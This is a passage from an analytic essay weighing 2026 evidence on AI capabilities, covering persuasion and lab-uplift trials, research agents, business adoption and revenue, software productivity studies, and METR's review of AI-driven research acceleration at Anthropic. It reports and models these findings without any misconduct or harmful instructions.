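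Even a perfect score on either test would leave much professional work untested. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that improve on such tests to become more useful in practice, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs.

### Persuasion

The strongest expert-level result outside mathematics and coding may be in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

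In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children. This is better evidence than a change in stated opinion, because people gave real money.

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. So AI may not understand people better than a good debater does. But a real campaign would have no reason to impose those limits, and the practical advantage would remain. The experiments covered only text. AI's lead might shrink or disappear against a canvasser at the door, who can also use her voice and face.

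### Biology and medicine

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The 153 participants used either language models from mid-2025 or only ordinary internet resources. About 5% of the AI group completed the full sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

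At the time of the trial, leading models already outscored experts on written tests about laboratory methods, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may misapply a correct answer. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out luck. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial can't distinguish no benefit from a modest one. It shows only that expert-level answers did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, not how much the same models would help a trained biologist.

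The differences have been much larger in medicine, though on a narrower task. In June 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease, as a doctor would. Its best version correctly diagnosed about 85% of the cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

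The doctors had to work without reference books, colleagues or search engines, which they would normally use for a difficult case. Most were generalists, while many of the cases called for a specialist. None of the patients were healthy, so the comparison didn't test how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only has a cold. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI could run a clinic, though it is good evidence that AI can reason through hard diagnoses.

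### Research papers

The forecasts of rapid change depend most on AI research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, introduces a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a good paper that hasn't been published yet, so it can't find the answer online. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then grade the agent's work.

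The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents, mainly running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own. But the result matches METR's November finding that its staff had no use for the AI tests that models designed, and Astra's mistake in the Epoch experiment. In all three cases, the models could do much of the technical work but lacked the judgement to make it useful.

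The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this, because the questions were given and a program could check the answers. An agent investigating how language models behave has to decide which experiment would answer its question, and it gets no signal if it chooses poorly.

### Results about yesterday's models

Trials take time to run and write up, and models change quickly. The best model in METR's first trial had a time horizon of about an hour. A year after that trial began, when METR reported on the follow-up, the leading model had a horizon of about 12 hours. The biology trial's models are now about 17 months old. If horizons have doubled every four months since then, the best current models have horizons about 19 times as long.

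It is therefore a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in December 2026. METR called the result a snapshot of early 2025. The Remote Labor Index is easier to keep current, because evaluators can grade a new model on the same projects within weeks. Even so, the 15.8% score is for Claude Fable 5, which has since had two successors.

Sceptics reasonably reply that, of the evidence here, only a randomised trial isolates the effect of using AI. Programmers who choose AI may be more enthusiastic or have easier tasks, so simply comparing them with their colleagues can't show what AI contributed. Random assignment removes such differences on average. Newer evidence isn't better if it can't separate AI's contribution from other factors, and the 2025 trial showed that impressions of AI's effect can be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

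But isolating a cause in 2025 doesn't tell us how large the effect is now. The finding about people's impressions should hold for longer than the finding about speed, because it concerns human judgement more than any particular model. Nobody has checked, though, whether people judge today's agents just as badly. Trials of assistance also measure how much a tool helps a person, while the scenarios depend mostly on agents that work without a person's help. Graded projects such as those in the Remote Labor Index are more relevant to those scenarios, even though they involve no randomisation.

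METR is considering several ways to get usable trials again, including higher pay, shorter experiments and a fixed list of tasks. A fixed list would stop programmers from holding back the work that AI does best, but the trial would be less realistic than the original, in which they did their own work. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would solve the problem of missing tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part.

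## Evidence from businesses, jobs and deployed systems

Researchers choose the tasks in trials and graded projects, but businesses choose their own and have a strong incentive to use any system that does professional work more cheaply than professionals do. If such a system were already in wide use, fewer people would hold the jobs it could do, the remaining workers would produce much more, and AI companies would collect a noticeable share of what firms used to spend on salaries.

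So far the wider economy looks fairly normal. Sceptics infer that AI must be much less capable than its test scores suggest.

### What a calm economy implies

A calm economy is stronger evidence against some claims than others. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI as good as professionals is already in wide use. The chance of seeing an economy this calm is perhaps 5% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the 30% should fall to about 2%.

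Suppose instead that the claim is that such AI will exist within two years. Even *AI 2027* describes a fairly calm economy in 2026, so the chance of seeing a calm economy might be 80% if this claim were true. Seeing one would then lower the 30% probability only to about 27%.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that firms take time to reorganise around a new technology, which is one reason to expect little disruption at first. Another is that AI saves much less time while people still have to check its work. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as professionals on OpenAI's GDPval tasks, but even if it had never made a mistake, human review of all its work would have cut the speedup to about 3.6 times. A small improvement can therefore greatly increase a system's effect if it leads people to trust the work without checking it.

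Companies may be slow to trust AI. After METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a record for autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

This reply can be tested, so it can't be used to explain away every lack of effects. If it is right, businesses should be spending much more on AI, workers should be getting large gains on some tasks, and those gains should shrink before they reach the final product.

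### What customers pay

Spending has grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These are actual sales, not annualised figures.

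| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from unnamed sources, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two companies also count revenue differently, so the table is only a rough comparison.

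Annualised figures are easier to get wrong. In early October, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, which Mills (2026) corrected to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* traces the mistake to investors who added 70% growth to an estimate of about $40 billion for August.

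Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so its revenue is good evidence of how much its models are used. The number of customers who had brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, and they include more than half of the Fortune 500. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, so demand is less broad than it appears from the number of customers.

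Investor subsidies can't explain most of the demand for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic nearly broke even while selling more than OpenAI. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, which fits the view that customers buy AI only because investors subsidise it.

Growth may be slowing, though. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter, about three times its growth rate in the third quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as in September and almost 20% below its target. The report attributes this to a disappointing new model. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and if prices halve while use doubles, revenue stays the same. Flat revenue is therefore weak evidence that businesses have stopped finding new uses for AI.

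Investors still expect a lot of growth. At its offer price in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including all potential shares, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened 34% higher, then lost more than half of that gain by the afternoon. This price shows that investors expect AI to become far more useful, but a company could justify it by selling very good assistants to most office workers without replacing any of them.

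These revenues are large for a young industry, but Anthropic's roughly $65 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to only about 0.1% of world output. If every dollar spent on AI saved customers three, the total saving would be about 0.3% of world output, which economists would struggle to distinguish from other year-to-year changes.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI, in response to the same question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Alex Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half.

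The Census figure measures how widely firms use AI but not how heavily, so a firm whose accountant occasionally consults a chatbot counts the same as one that runs agents all day. Heavy use seems to be much rarer. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, though that was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

Software developers adopted agents much faster. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces of coding agents. It estimated that 16 to 23% of the projects had used agents, only months after these tools appeared in the first half of 2025.

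McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

The flat 37% is some of the better evidence for the sceptics, because companies should profit more from agents as they gain experience with them. But the figure doesn't capture the size of the gains, since a firm whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 5% answers "yes" both times. Competition can also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so AI could make the work much cheaper without raising anyone's profits.

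### A company that doubled its code

Large effects should be easiest to find in software, where AI is strongest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told his engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (packages of code changes that the company accepts into its product) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

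The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with experience.

To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold at the developers' actual level of use. Output took roughly nine months of use to double.

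The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was similar for junior and senior developers. It was larger in code the company started since 2022 and barely present in its oldest code. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on large, old projects they knew well.

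Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more and more of them approved code without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Developers undid changes no more often than before, so quality hadn't obviously fallen, though the rate of undone changes would miss faults nobody had noticed yet.

He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical company would get. The company they studied put no limit on its engineers' use of AI, and the engineers chose when to start and how much to use it. Even so, the result is strong evidence that AI can have a large effect inside a real business, and that the effect can take most of a year to appear.

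### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

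| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Almost all of the gain disappears between the first row and the last. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between the two (0.25), so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review, test and release it.

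For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), this elasticity implies:

output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Unlimited code raises it by 26%, because human effort then sets the limit. If AI could also review and release the code, both inputs would grow, and doubling them would double output. So AI could write better code for years with little effect on the number of releases, which could then rise suddenly when AI takes over the last human stage.

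This model fits both sides' expectations. At the software company, reviewing became the bottleneck once coding sped up, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the company then automated much of its reviewing within months, so some bottlenecks don't last long.

A count of releases may also understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month will still have 12 releases a year if AI lets it put twice as many improvements into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people use the new software. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, they found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor, or good ones take time to find users.

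The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where much of the value of coding agents may lie. It is still the best evidence that a large gain at one task can produce a small gain in finished work.

Earlier estimates were smaller. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. They found that using AI had raised developers' output by 3.6% and that experienced programmers got nearly all of the benefit. Their estimate mostly predates agents that work alone, and they used a different method, so we can't tell from the two studies exactly how much the effect has grown.

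### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

People may be spending some of the time AI saves them on work that wasn't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data that would once have taken days to make but isn't very important. If AI lets someone finish three times as many tasks, but each extra task is worth a quarter as much as her usual ones, the value of her work rises only 1.5-fold.

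On one value question, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. They therefore expect steady improvement rather than a sudden change.

There are good reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged AI in its 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

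The programmers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated theirs by the same factor, their reported 3x would really be about 2x. That would still be a large gain, but nobody has measured this error for today's tools.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were starting to replace people, beginners would probably be among the first affected, because they tend to get the simplest and best-specified tasks. The August update to "Canaries", a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. It doesn't find widespread displacement of workers in general.

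Wu, however, finds no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings could be right. Suppose 15% of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs, and employers there hire 19% fewer of them. About 3% of young graduates then have to look elsewhere. If two-thirds of those find other work, graduate unemployment rises by only about one percentage point, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

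The spread of remote work is another possible cause of the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers could have become less willing to hire them even if AI didn't exist. One test would be to look at young people in jobs that are easy to do remotely but hard for AI. If their employment has fallen just as much, remote work is the better explanation. Until someone convincingly separates the two causes, the 19% gap is suggestive evidence that AI has affected beginners, but weak evidence that it can replace experienced professionals.

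### Replacement so far and change next year

AI revenue gives a rough upper limit on how many workers AI has replaced. If customers spent all $115 billion a year on replacing workers, at a tenth of what those workers cost, AI would be doing about $1.15 trillion worth of work, or roughly 1% of world output. The true figure must be far lower, because much of the money pays for chatbot subscriptions and tools that help people who keep their jobs. Together with the employment data, this makes it very unlikely that AI has already widely replaced professionals.

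The same data provide little evidence about 2027. Even with unlimited access to AI and an order to use it, the software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output. If an AI that could do most professional work came out in January 2027, a typical company would probably take at least that long to rely on it, and official statistics would appear later still. The economy could therefore show little change for most of a year after expert-level AI arrived.

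The delay could also be much shorter than it was for coding tools. The developers in that study had to learn how to work with AI, but people would have less to learn if an agent could take over a whole job. Earlier signs would probably come from inside firms. For example, companies might stop reviewing agents' work without seeing more mistakes, McKinsey's 37% figure might start to rise, or the number of software releases might begin to grow as fast as the amount of code.

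## Evidence from inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies can use the strongest models months before customers can, and use them to build the next ones. If AI is making skilled work much faster, the effect should appear in these companies before it appears in business surveys or official statistics.

A speedup in AI research would also bring forecast dates closer. The trends in time horizons and test scores come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. Suppose extending those trends puts a milestone four years away. If AI doubles the pace of research, the milestone is two years away, and if the pace doubles again after the first year, it is 18 months away.

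Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research. Some sources, such as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, use the term only for AI that designs its successor without human involvement. Anthropic hasn't reached that point, but the evidence suggests that a weaker version of the loop has started there, with people still in charge.

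### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. If better software doubles the efficiency of its AI, the same chips can do twice as much research. But good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

The loop accelerates only if efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The table shows a simple version of this model in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

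| Efficiency doublings per doubling of research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 5 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | About 20 months |

It is unclear whether the real figure is above one. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models this figure.

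Limited computing power for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests this rough formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling the labour without adding chips for experiments therefore makes research only about 46% faster. In the last row of the table, doubling AI labour would then yield 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.8, doublings of efficiency, which is less than one, so the loop would slow down. To accelerate on labour alone, it would need a figure above 1.8 in place of the 1.5. However, better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would lower that threshold.

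In a self-sustaining loop, research would keep getting faster even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. AI tools could instead double a company's pace once and then leave it there, so evidence that AI has sped up research doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far of how fast an AI company is progressing. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of sources, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

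METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

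The estimate depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR knows them only as Models 2, 3 and 4. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, put the speedup at 1.5x or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7x, and METR got 1.9x by adding newer models. Progress may have been accelerating throughout, but a few recent scores can also greatly change the slope of a short trend line.

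METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic was using more of it, but the growth hadn't sped up. METR's guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. The extra speed is 1.9 − 1, or 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's contribution on its own would give:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

By this estimate, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. With the same 80% share, the ends of the confidence interval give speedups of 1.4x and 2.4x. The old rate already included some help from AI, so the speedup over research done without AI would be somewhat larger.

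The timing of the acceleration is part of the evidence for AI's role. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes that it seems to have begun in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that these other causes can't explain why the acceleration has lasted. Staff also described trying many more ideas than before. One said people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

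Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

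METR looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power, or better algorithms. It found no evidence of a major one, but it isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

### The evidence nobody else can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and which of METR's conclusions depended on it.

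McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

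Toby Ord made the strongest public criticism of the evidence. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that after allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI still caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave about 2x. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because later models' scores can reflect the jump even if the analysis excludes Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the 2x estimate more seriously. Outsiders can't assess that evidence, but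 they can watch the scores of future models, which would keep rising at the faster rate if the speedup lasted and return to roughly the old rate if the jump was a one-off.

METR warns that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, might have been abnormally slow. If the normal rate were 30% higher than Anthropic's rate in that period, the 1.9x would shrink to about 1.5x.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced of it.

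A more basic problem is that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Ramez Naam looked at real research tasks at OpenAI, which are closer to the work the loop depends on, and found much slower growth than METR's trend would predict, though his measure is fragile. The index might also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

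Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks likely, since even Ord's reading implies a 40% increase. A doubling is plausible but less certain, and it is even less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

### From faster staff to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much higher figure than METR's. The average had been about six times for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and about four for Claude Mythos Preview.

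METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Another reason for caution is that programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

The 12x figure describes labour uplift, or how much more productive workers are with AI. Even if it were accurate, it wouldn't mean that AI progress was 12 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which doesn't increase just because staff work faster.

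Redwood Research explains that "productivity" can mean several things here. One measure is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. Another is how many times as many employees it would need, which is a larger number because adding employees helps less than speeding everyone up by the same factor. A third is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, including work that people did only because AI made it easy.

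Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the speed of progress differ widely. Redwood estimates about 5x and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, which implies about 40x, given the reported uplift of 4x. Redwood was very sceptical and thought that a true 40x uplift would much more than double the speed of progress.

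A simple power law can turn each estimate into a prediction for other amounts of uplift:

progress = uplift^k, where k = ln 2 / ln(uplift needed for 2x)

For Redwood's figure, k is about 0.43, and 12^0.43 is about 2.9. The results below are calculated from the three estimates and are not the organisations' own forecasts.

| Estimate | Uplift needed for 2x progress | Progress if uplift is 12x | Uplift needed for 1.7x progress |
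|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5x | 2.9x | 3.5x |
| AI Futures Project | 8x | 2.3x | 5x |
| Anthropic (implied) | 40x | 1.6x | 18x |

If either of the first two estimates is right and AI accounts for a 1.7x speedup, the true uplift at Anthropic is about 3.5x to 5x. Its employees would then be overstating their productivity by a factor of two to four. That would be a larger error than in the 2025 trial, but it is believable for a quick poll with undefined terms.

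Anthropic's implied figure gives 1.6x, close to the 1.7x from METR's estimate, so it may be a decent guide to what poll answers mean for progress, even if a real 40x uplift would do far more than double progress. But one match between two very uncertain numbers is not much evidence.

The power law is also a simplification. Redwood's fuller model applies its research formula only to algorithms, which it thinks drive about two-thirds of progress, and attributes the rest to larger training runs. With 12x labour and no extra experiment compute, this gives:

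⅔ × 12^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 2.9

But Redwood says the exponent on labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Over that range, the same 12x would speed up progress by 1.7x to 4.1x. Better surveys alone couldn't determine the speedup, because nobody has measured how much a shortage of experiments holds researchers back.

Redwood guessed that Mythos Preview provided about 1.55x labour uplift, which in its model speeds up progress by a bit less than 1.2x. METR's estimate for October is much higher, so either Anthropic's newer models are far more useful to researchers or Redwood's guess was too low.

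### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because researchers also have to choose experiments and check the code.

Anthropic reported in September that, according to its automation index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the result.

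If Claude did that 26% without taking any human time, and nothing else changed, staff could complete about 1.35 times as much work. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, where people lead, so the index is a poor measure of the current speedup. It is more useful for tracking whether AI is moving from assistance to autonomous research, which the strict form of recursive self-improvement requires.

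thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reaches nearly full automation by the end of that year. Two points don't fix a curve, however. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches half in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points would have passed half in October 2026. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining tasks are harder to hand over.

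OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs help this often can still be useful, but running more copies would require more people to supervise them.

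OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express. The difficult step will probably be moving from well-defined tasks to choosing the research questions, which agents failed at in the Princeton team's test with unpublished papers. METR found that Anthropic's staff still make the most important contributions, which suggests that the same gap remains inside the company with the best-documented speedup.

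### Anthropic's threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is similar to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, doesn't seem close to meeting this condition.

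The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling progress requires much more than doubling productivity per researcher, as the conversions above show.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said the speedup was still less than twofold. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

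On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model.

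Basing a safety rule on expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. It also redacted METR's account of its forecasts for future models.

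McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision, and the promised report appears not to have come out by early December. If it includes the scores of Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders could at least test Ord's objection.

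### What Anthropic stands to gain

METR did its work while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The company listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and that most employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Anthropic and its staff therefore benefit if investors believe its models are improving quickly.

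Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim that AI speeds up its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to make AI that builds better AI, and that the company warns it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is one blogger's interpretation of a long legal document, but it is a good reason not to treat the automation index as a neutral measurement.

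Anthropic also has reasons to make the acceleration look smaller. Meeting the threshold brings calls for tighter security and closer monitoring, and gives governments a stronger reason to intervene. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public risk report understated the acceleration overall. If Anthropic had wanted only to impress investors, it would be unlikely to have understated its speed two months before filing to sell shares.

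METR has less at stake. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and it depends on their goodwill for future investigations. Its estimate is better evidence than anything a company publishes about itself, but Anthropic decided which of METR's reasons the public could read.

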